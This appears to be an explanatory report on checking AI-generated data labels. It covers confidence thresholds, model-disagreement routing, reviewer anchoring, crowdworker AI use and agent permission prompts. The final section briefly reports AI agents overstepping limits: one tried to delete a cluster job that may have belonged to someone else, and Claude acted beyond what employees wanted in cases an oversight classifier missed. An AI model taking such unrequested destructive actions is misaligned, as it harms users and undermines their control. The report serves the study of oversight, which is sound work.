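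Confidence thresholds don't carry over between models either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), five LLMs and three trained people assigned codes from a list of 72 to teachers' messages. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share of codes that matched the human coders rose from 17% at its lowest confidence to 83% at 0.9 or above. GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9, so a threshold there would have sent all its codes to people. Gemini 3.5 Flash was about as likely to match the coders at 0.5 as just below 0.9. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a routing system for e-commerce data, recommends recalibrating or retraining the router for each new pair of models.

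Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI models from 2025 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. A shared misconception or a habit of favouring one option can lead a model to repeat a wrong answer.

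### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

An office that picks a threshold by eye can't say how many errors will get past it. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give a procedure that limits the error with a known probability:

1. The office chooses a limit on the average error, ε, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, α. Both might be 5%.
2. The model labels every record and gives each label an uncertainty score.
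3. Experts label a random sample of the whole dataset.
4. For each possible threshold, the procedure uses the sample to estimate the errors that would enter the dataset if the office accepted every label below it. It counts them as a share of all records and adds a margin for sampling error. The resulting upper bound is too low with a probability of at most α.
5. Starting from the most certain labels, the threshold moves up until the bound exceeds ε.
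6. Experts label every record at or above that threshold.

The average error in the finished dataset is then at most ε, with probability at least 1 − α. For topic labels, the average error is the share of labels that are wrong. For numerical values, it could be the average squared difference from the expert's value.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but errors then turn up early in the ranking, the threshold stays low, and the experts have to label more records. It also holds when the procedure tests thousands of thresholds, because the total error can only grow as the office accepts more labels. The true error therefore first passes ε at a single point, and the procedure can accept too many labels only if its bound is too low at that point, which happens with a probability of at most α.

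Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-4o's labels for political bias in news articles, headlines about global warming, and misinformation. The model disagreed with the experts on 38%, 25% and 19% of the items. With ε and α at 5%, the procedure kept the error within the limit and saved 14%, 28% and 18% of the expert labels. Reviewing every label with at least 10% uncertainty instead left errors in 10.1% of the headlines and 7.1% of the misinformation labels. A 5% cut-off met the limit on all three tasks but saved less than 3% of the expert labels for misinformation.

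Those savings are modest because GPT-4o was often wrong and its confidence did not predict its errors very well. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the saving on political bias from 14% to 42%. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the procedure to two thresholds. A fast model labels the easiest records, a slower reasoning model labels the middle group, and people label the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost by 78.5% compared with having experts label everything, while keeping the error below 5%. In the same study, scores based on the model's internal probabilities were more reliable than its stated confidence.

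A limit on average error doesn't protect small groups of records. A 2% limit on the complaints table permits 2,000 wrong labels, which could include every safety complaint. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case where a model is confident but always wrong about one group, and unsure but always right about another, so the experts would spend their time on the group without errors. To correct for this, the office can have experts label a small sample from each group and adjust that group's confidence scores to match the results. It should also set separate limits for the groups it cares about most, or send all apparent safety complaints to a person regardless of confidence.

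The procedure also defines an error as a difference from the expert's label, so it treats the experts as always right. In the routing example, the 2,000 unseen errors make up 2% of the table, so the table would meet a 2% limit if the reviewer were perfect. The errors that the reviewer misses or adds raise the share of wrong labels to 2.74%. Reviewer error also distorts the sample. A checker with the same two rates would report about 3,360 errors among the 90,000 accepted labels instead of 2,000, because they would miss 400 real errors and object to 1,760 correct labels. The procedure would then send people more records than the limit requires.

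Liu and colleagues give evidence that this assumption can fail even with trained coders. They showed an independent education expert pairs of code sets without revealing the source of each. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's codes 51.5% of the time. The human coders agreed with each other fairly well on one code, about teaching English language skills, but the expert endorsed it just 30% of the time when only a person had applied it, compared with 61% when only the model had. Another expert might have judged differently, but treating these coders as the standard would have counted many defensible labels as errors.

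### Sending disagreements to people

An office can also run two models and have people look only at the records where they disagree. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this approach to extract doctors' names, addresses and consultation hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. The method has two layers:

1. Two models from different developers read the same page.
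2. Where they give the same value for a field, the system accepts it.
3. Where they differ, a person looks at the page and both readings and decides.
4. A separate team of two other models and another person does the same work.
5. Where the two teams' results match, the value becomes final. A subject expert settles the remaining conflicts.

Yi tested the method on one page with about 380 fields, checking the results against a transcription that two people had made without a model. The four models got 4.4% to 14.1% of the words wrong. The word error rate fell to 3.0% and 0.8% for the two teams after the first layer of review, and to 0.3% after the second. The two first-layer reviewers looked at 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer looked at 16. One person was both a first-layer reviewer and the final reviewer, so the second layer was less independent than the design intends.

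For a larger dataset of 13,595 fields, the pairs of models agreed on 88% and 86% of fields. Agreement was 80% and 75% before Yi discarded 150 of the 210 columns of text, including those where the models agreed least, so the higher figures partly reflect selection. A check of 60 accepted fields found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of almost 5%.

The method assumes that the models make mistakes independently. From the word error rates of the first pair, 8.7% and 4.4%, Yi calculates that both models would be wrong on at most 0.4% of fields. The two errors that remained after both layers show how this assumption can fail. In the name Douvillé, the accent had printed as a faint dot, and all three models that transcribed the entry left it out. In "Taibout", which was split across two lines by a hyphen, three of the four models read "Taitbout". Yi attributes this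 error to the unclear print, but Paris also has a rue Taitbout, so the models may have substituted a name from their training data. Both fields went to human reviewers because the transcriptions differed in other ways, but the reviewers chose the wrong reading each time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared error is

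p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate of shared errors if the models err independently, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. If the agent is wrong on 5% of labels and a second model is wrong on 10%, they share errors on 0.5% of labels when their errors are independent, but on as many as 5% if the second model repeats every mistake the agent makes. Suppose these rates apply to the complaints table and the correlation is 0.3. The models would then share about 2,460 of the agent's 5,000 errors, compared with 500 under independence, so disagreement would expose only about half of the agent's errors.

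That correlation is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.25 and 0.42 across 15 open-weight models, depending on how they read the models' judgements and which models they paired. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but had little effect on how often both models made the same error. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairs from the same family shared errors on 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families on 8.9%. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. An office choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy before considering who developed it.

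The formula applies to yes-or-no judgements. A choice among many labels gives some extra protection because two wrong models may pick different labels, but they often pick the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

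Voting and routing use disagreement differently, though. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those 15 models was right. If a person had reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, the only wrong answers left unreviewed would have been unanimous ones, on at most 1.6% of the questions. But the review queue would have been long, because one weak model can disagree with many correct answers.

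Yi expects the method to need less human work and become more accurate as models improve, because better models will agree more often. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Both could be right, since better models may make fewer errors in total while disagreement exposes a smaller share of them. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a company that accepts confident labels from one model and sends the rest to a person, with a second person to settle any conflict. The company doesn't use extra models as voters because they often repeat the first model's label.

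Models can also agree because they all miss the same code. In Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, human coders assigned 63% of the codes that all five models assigned, but only 12% of those that a single model assigned, so agreement was informative but far from proof. However, 32% of the codes that people assigned were ones that no model had assigned, and a rule that sends reviewers only the cases where models disagree would never have sent them these omissions.

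Software can detect some shared errors without correct labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. Software could similarly ask the models whether a complaint is mainly about billing and, separately, whether it is mainly about something else. This check misses errors when models consistently give the wrong answer, and models trained to answer consistently rarely contradict themselves.

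An office can combine these signals. *TRAE* (2026), a system for labelling companies' sustainability information, accepts a label automatically only if several agents agree and their confidence is high. Confidence was much better calibrated for labels that all the agents agreed on. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sends people the records where the model is least confident and the labelling rules conflict most. An LLM then helps the user correct the label and improve the rules, so reviewing one complaint about a double charge could lead to a rule change that corrects the label on every similar complaint.

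### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Confidence scores and disagreements only rank records that are already in the table, so a reviewer who relies on them won't see the 400 complaints that disappeared in the join. A program that misreads a branch's dates also won't mark them as uncertain. An agent that can stop and ask has an advantage here, because it can ask about a rule that affects many records. A person can answer "Does this branch write the month first?" in a few seconds, and the answer could prevent thousands of dates from being misread. The agent that asked the animal-tracking curators about sensor types did something similar.

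But an agent can only ask about problems it notices. In Fadlallah's study of data cleaning, an agent could refer doubtful cases to a person. Its most elaborate configuration, which combined data summaries, executable checks, retrieved evidence and a cautious repair policy, found only 30% of the planted errors. A person who waits for the agent's questions will never hear about the other 70%.

The number of referrals was also a poor indicator of how capable the agent was. On the original data, the most elaborate configuration referred 11% of its decisions to a person. A bare model given only column names and a few sample rows referred 9%, although it found less than 1% of the planted errors. Two configurations with executable checks referred nothing. Each run produced only about three or four decisions, so these percentages are based on very few cases.

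With the cautious policy, the agent made no repairs in the tests with planted errors. Its rates of unsafe and unnecessary changes were zero with and without the policy. Nobody reviewed the cases it referred, so the study can't show whether a person would have resolved them correctly or whether they were worth a person's time.

Fadlallah used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and showed it no more than ten sample records. A stronger agent with more context would probably notice more, but it would still have to judge for itself what it might be missing. For the complaints table, the office should let the agent raise questions at any point, but shouldn't assume the records are correct when it raises none. A person should see some records whether or not the agent asks, including labels below the tested threshold, labels that differ from a second model's, and anything that might be a safety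 complaint.

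## Checking a label or value that a model has suggested

A complaint in the review queue usually arrives with the agent's label filled in. This saves typing, but the reviewer sees the agent's answer before forming their own, which can lead to two kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when an employee approves fifty labels without opening the complaints. Anchoring is the tendency to judge something differently after seeing a suggested value. An anchored reviewer may read the whole complaint and still find the suggested label "delivery" more plausible than they would have if the box had been empty. Reminders to pay attention probably help less with anchoring, since the anchored reviewer is already paying attention.

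Two large experiments cover different parts of the problem. Beck and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could count the errors people caught, but everyone in their experiment saw suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people with and without suggestions, but on a task that has no agreed right answers.

### Which wrong suggestions people notice

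Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for small paid tasks. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions for one year and one category "according to the AI". Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that LLMs had made on similar reports, and experts had already established the correct figures.

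Everyone saw the same ten tables. In the first three, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the other seven, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones.

| Error in the suggestion | What the reviewer had to do | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | Compare the digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | Check the row and column | About 77% |
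| Number that doesn't meet the definitions | Apply the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. They required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount. Most participants still accepted figures that were in the right place in the table but broke the rules.

Participants also rejected a correct answer when they didn't understand it. A table from BlackBerry listed emissions from purchased electricity under two accounting methods, and only 21% of participants accepted the suggested figure, which was correct. Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all seven without looking.

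In the complaints table, a request for a refund on a late parcel would be hard to check because the right label depends on whether the office files such cases under billing or delivery. The office should settle that rule before review starts. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, can't be expected to know the rule, and they won't find it by reading the request more carefully.

Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, and they took equally long whether their own answer was right or wrong. An office therefore can't expect to find doubtful labels by looking for where reviewers slowed down.

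### Effort, bonuses and attitudes

Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions, which fits the idea that people avoid extra work.

Requiring participants to supply a corrected figure didn't reduce their accuracy. In the simple comparison, accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics. Participants who had to supply a figure missed more errors, but they also changed fewer correct values to wrong ones. Having to write down the right answer may stop people from rejecting a figure on a vague suspicion.

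The value of that trade depends on how many suggestions are wrong. Suppose requiring a replacement label lowers the detection rate by 3 percentage points and the overcorrection rate by 4. With four wrong suggestions for every three right ones, as in the experiment, the two effects cancel out. In a table of 100,000 complaints with 5% wrong labels, the reviewer would miss 150 more errors but wrongly change 3,800 fewer correct labels. An office with an accurate agent should therefore probably require a replacement label.

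Beck and colleagues propose another arrangement, in which one group judges the suggestions and a second group corrects those the first rejects. This removes the reward for accepting a suggestion. The second group could also restore correct values that the first rejected by mistake, though the experiment didn't test this.

Half the participants could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 payment by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this bonus made no clear difference to how well they checked the suggestions. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but a bonus also can't help someone who doesn't understand the definitions. Early errors had no clear effect either. People whose first three suggestions were all wrong checked the later ones about as well as people whose first three were all right, so an office can't assume that a few mistakes will make reviewers suspicious.

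Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the groups with more favourable views, so a typical pool of reviewers may tend to accept suggestions.

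This doesn't mean an office should hire sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so suspicion was usually justified. In a table with 5% wrong labels, 19 labels are correct for every one that is wrong, and the same sceptics might do more harm than good by changing correct labels. The survey also measured attitudes people already had, so it can't show whether warning reviewers about AI would make them more accurate.

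### Labels that move towards the model

The experiment by Beck and colleagues can't show how much the suggestions themselves changed people's answers, because participants might have misread the definitions without any help. Schroeder and colleagues had an unassisted group for comparison. Their 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations, and the main dataset consisted of 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York. There were 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or unmet community needs, and an excerpt could have several. Five people labelled each excerpt in each of these conditions:

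- no suggestions
- a list of labels from GPT-4 below the text
- the same list, identified as coming from AI
- GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form

The suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 or 79 seconds with either list, and 66 seconds with highlighted labels. Some of the increase may be because the assisted groups also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. With a list from another model, Llama 3.1, the average was 91 seconds.

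The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of the five annotators chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the format. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

Annotators who saw suggestions seem to have read the excerpts and found the model's interpretation reasonable, rather than simply being careless, which fits anchoring better than automation bias. Each annotator answered two test questions with fairly obvious answers, and the assisted groups failed them no more often than the others did. Annotators in the assisted groups also reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident.

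Such a shift can change the conclusions of a study. Annotators working without suggestions marked "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Annotators given a list of suggestions from GPT-4 marked it in 19, which tied it for second most common. A researcher who reported that data had persuaded many of these New Yorkers would have relied largely on the model's reading, even though five people had reviewed every excerpt.

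Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence when they have all seen the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more systematic errors when correcting suggestions and more random errors when labelling from scratch. A majority vote removes many random errors, but it is much less likely to remove an error that several reviewers made because they saw the same wrong suggestion.

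GPT-4's labels may still have been better than those from the unassisted group. The annotators were crowdworkers who agreed only moderately with one another before seeing any suggestions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers did text-coding tasks from 14 research papers and agreed with other human coders less than LLMs did. The education expert in the study by Liu and colleagues also preferred a model's codes to a trained person's about half the time. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues therefore shows that suggestions change labels substantially, but not whether the new labels are worse.

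### Why reviewed labels can't grade the model

An office that has paid for 1,000 reviewed complaints will be tempted to use them to measure how good the agent is. Studies often report such results as an F1 score, the measure that Fadlallah used for planted errors. For labels, it is calculated from two shares. Precision, P, is the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels. Recall, R, is the share of the reference labels that the model also gave. The score is their harmonic mean:

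F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose the agent marks 20 complaints as safety complaints. Reviewers who haven't seen its labels also mark 20, and 10 complaints are in both groups. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the agent's precision and recall are both 0.5, so its F1 is 0.5. Now suppose a new team starts from the agent's labels. They keep the 10 that the first reviewers also marked and accept 6 of the agent's other 10. They also overlook 6 of the 10 safety complaints that the agent missed, because nothing draws their attention to them. Their reference set contains 20 complaints, 16 of which the agent marked, so its F1 rises to 0.8 even though its labels haven't changed.

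Schroeder and colleagues found increases of this size. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4's labels on the New York excerpts, first against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, then against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's list.

| Label | Reference made without suggestions | Reference made with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
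| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The largest increase was 0.56, for "health education and support". The annotators and GPT-4 seem to have understood this label differently until the annotators saw the model's version. They mostly agreed on "post-pandemic future" from the start, so the score stayed the same. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its own suggestions.

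These scores would be unfair even if every accepted suggestion were right. A model should be tested against a reference that doesn't depend on its answers, and here the model's answers helped create the reference. Grading a different model wouldn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted people, so labels reviewed with GPT-4's suggestions would probably inflate Llama's score too.

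An office can still publish reviewed labels and use them for analysis, as long as it explains how it produced them. To measure the agent's accuracy, it needs a separate set of labels from people who haven't seen the agent's answers.

### Judging first and seeing the suggestion later

In blind review, a person judges the record before seeing the model's answer. Duolingo, a company that makes a language-learning app, worked this way when it labelled short sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as age group or diet. The labels help it match sentences to the characters in the app. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, describe the process:

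1. Experts improve the labelling rules, using patterns that an LLM has found in earlier examples.
2. An annotator labels each sentence without seeing the model's answer.
3. The team compares the annotator's labels with the model's.
4. A senior expert reviews selected disagreements and a random selection of other labels.
5. The annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence against it.

The model's answer is still useful at the fourth step, because people leave things out. Gao and colleagues compared labels from earlier routine work with the corrected ones. Annotators were usually right when they applied a label (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels), but they often failed to apply one that fitted (recall was often around 0.5). In one case, the model correctly inferred from an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the speaker was vegetarian,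 which the annotator had missed. The model made different mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mother.

The recall figure probably understates how well the annotators did. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the model and the original annotators disagreed, and they had changed some of the rules since the original labelling. No comparison group saw the model's answers first, so the study doesn't show how much anchoring the blind step prevented. An LLM had also helped to write the rules, so the model may have influenced the annotators indirectly.

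A much smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. Two annotators checked an LLM's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts, and agreed with each other and with the model on 70–80% of the labels. When they then labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers dropped blind labelling and had the annotators check another 160 texts with the labels visible.

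That was a reasonable choice for a small project, but it is weak evidence that suggestions are harmless. A test with two people and 40 texts is too small to reveal a moderate shift in their labels, and agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The instructions also asked annotators to mark any emotion that a text might evoke in a general reader, so many different answers would have been defensible.

The two studies that timed annotators also differ on whether working blind is slower. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people without suggestions were the fastest group, possibly because those with suggestions had more to read. The Polish annotators were checking a complete list of yes-or-no answers, so working blind meant filling in the whole list themselves. An office can find out which is faster for its own form by timing reviewers on fifty complaints with suggestions and fifty without.

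### When blind review is worth the time

Suppose a reviewer takes one minute to check a complaint with the label visible and a minute and a half without it. Blind review of all 100,000 complaints would add about 830 hours to the 1,670 that ordinary review takes. For a random sample of 500, it would add about four hours. Few offices would spend the extra 830 hours, but four hours is a small addition if it gives them an unbiased estimate of the agent's accuracy.

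Blind labels are worth paying for in any set that will test a model. They are also worth paying for when the office will publish counts that depend on judgement, such as how many customers felt that staff had misled them, because a modest shift in the labels could change the main finding. Whether they are worthwhile for training data depends on its purpose. If the aim is to teach a new model how the office's own experts classify complaints, labels anchored to a model's suggestions partly defeat that aim.

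Blind review is harder to justify when the right answer is on the screen and needs no interpretation. A reviewer checking an invoice amount has to look at the invoice whether or not the model's value is hidden. Typing the amount independently takes more work than a quick comparison but would catch some errors that the comparison misses. Researchers who extract data for systematic reviews face the same trade-off. For low-stakes fields, it may be cheaper to get an independent value from a program that reads the invoice a second time.

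For difficult complaints, the office could show the agent's label only after the reviewer has chosen one, as Duolingo does. The form should store both the first answer, which ordinary review doesn't collect, and the final one. If a reviewer changes 200 of 1,000 answers after seeing the agent's labels, someone can read a few dozen of those complaints and judge whether the changes were improvements.

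The extra time can also save time later. Gao and colleagues refined their rules using about 3,000 sentences or fewer for each label, then put the rules into prompts for an LLM. Labelling that had taken annotators about two weeks now takes about three hours. An office could likewise have people work carefully through a small set of complaints, correct the rules, and then have the agent relabel the whole table.

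### Reviewers who ask a model themselves

Hiding the agent's label achieves little if the reviewer pastes the complaint into a chatbot. The check then compares two models, which may make the same mistake. The office could get a second model's label directly for much less than a person's wage.

The best evidence on how often online workers get answers from ChatGPT comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with the times of the workers' paid tasks, covering 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had supplied all or part of an answer while the worker was doing the task.

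Of these workers, 68% had done this at least once, but only 1% of the submissions were assisted, and the rate didn't rise over the three years. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and the reported rates imply that even they used ChatGPT in only about 5–6% of their submissions.

This is reassuring, but the study covers only ChatGPT, and three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service at least monthly. Most of the submissions were for varied research studies, which may differ from a long labelling job, and assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. Half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings, numbers or similar answers, which are the kind a data reviewer gives.

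Any checks researchers made before paying didn't separate assisted submissions from unassisted ones. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. They also approved all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record.

Rates of LLM use are much higher on some other platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey with written answers in the summer of 2025. They found signs of LLM use, such as pasted text, among fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform for small online tasks. They couldn't confirm individual cases, but a few mistaken flags wouldn't explain such a large gap. When they asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical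 Turk reduced LLM use but also lowered the quality of the answers. An office that hires online reviewers should therefore choose the platform carefully and ask people not to use AI before it tries technical restrictions.

Professional annotators also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so.

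Labels copied from a model are hard to recognise. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed LLM use, most often from the writing style or from suspiciously fast work. But a topic label has no writing style, and a fast reviewer may simply be good at the job.

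Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical test that can detect reviewers who copy an LLM, even when the right answers aren't known. The office first gets labels from the LLM that reviewers are likely to use, then checks whether reviewers agree with one another beyond what those labels would predict. Suppose some of the complaints that the LLM labels "delivery" are really about billing. Reviewers who read the complaints will tend to pick out the same ones. A reviewer who copies the LLM will label them all "delivery", so that person's answers don't help predict which ones the others picked out. The method depends on enough reviewers doing the work honestly, and on the office guessing roughly which model the others use.

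### When the person improves on the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compiles 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a data reviewer does.

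One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. With the birds, people could often see that the AI was wrong. People who could barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one had little basis for deciding when to overrule it. The AI was wrong on 27% of the hotel reviews, so by the break-even formula, people could make the result worse than the AI's alone only if their overcorrection rate was more than 37% of their detection rate.

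These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers, finds a similar pattern with generative AI in an almost entirely different set of studies. As models improve, more labelling tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews, at least for reviewers without special knowledge. If crowdworkers are less reliable than LLMs at coding text, having them correct an LLM's topic labels may well make the labels worse. A complaints officer with ten years' experience could be more reliable than the LLM, and the office can find out by having that officer label a few hundred complaints without seeing the model's labels.

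Showing the reviewer more information about each suggestion doesn't reliably help. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* finds that people improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained its answers, but this finding comes from comparing different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out. A reviewer who has already seen the model's answer is more likely to share its errors, so an office that wants this benefit should collect the two judgements separately and then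 combine them.

Another option is to give people and the agent different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that did this, too few to show an effect. In *AutoAnalysis*, studies with some division of labour had better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. For the complaints table, the agent could label the routine complaints while the experienced officer decides what counts as a safety complaint and labels the unclear ones without a suggestion.

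## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Somebody can correct a wrong label in the complaints table later, but a deletion takes effect at once. Many agents therefore stop before such an action and show a permission prompt, a short request to allow or refuse one step. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is the best-studied example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that, in manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs commands, edits files or reads files outside the folder where it started. The people in these studies were mostly working on code, but an agent that curates data runs many of the same commands.

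An employee can approve an action in a second, but checking it first can take much longer. Suppose the agent proposes running `rm exports/branch_07*` to remove an old copy of one branch's complaints. The employee has to know that `rm` deletes files and that the asterisk matches every name beginning with "branch_07", including a corrected file that arrived yesterday. Before approving an overwrite, they need to know whether another copy of the file exists, and before approving an export, they need to know who can open the destination.

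The best argument for asking users to approve an agent's actions is that they know what they meant, and whether an action is right often depends on that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

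Some approvals also cover later actions that the user never sees. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one of them, Claude Cowork, users couldn't withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it.

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans. In auto mode, an LLM-based classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed action, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing this classifier with people.

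A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

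| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

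Most commands in real work are safe, so each extra catch requires far more approvals than in the experiment. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then at the experiment's rates people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier had allowed. At five seconds each, that would take more than 240 hours. An office might accept that much reviewing to protect irreplaceable records, but keeping a backup would be better.

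Giving the person the final decision could make things worse. If testers had seen only the 937 blocked commands and could have overruled the classifier, their answers would have let 800 of them run. A warning beside each command would probably have made them more careful, but the experiment didn't test this. An office that lets employees override an automated block should at least ask for a reason or a second person's agreement.

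### How far the experiment applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The result also depends on which dangerous commands the testers saw. If those commands resembled the ones Anthropic designed the classifier to block, 89% is too high. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

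The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may also have approved commands that they would refuse on their employer's database. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

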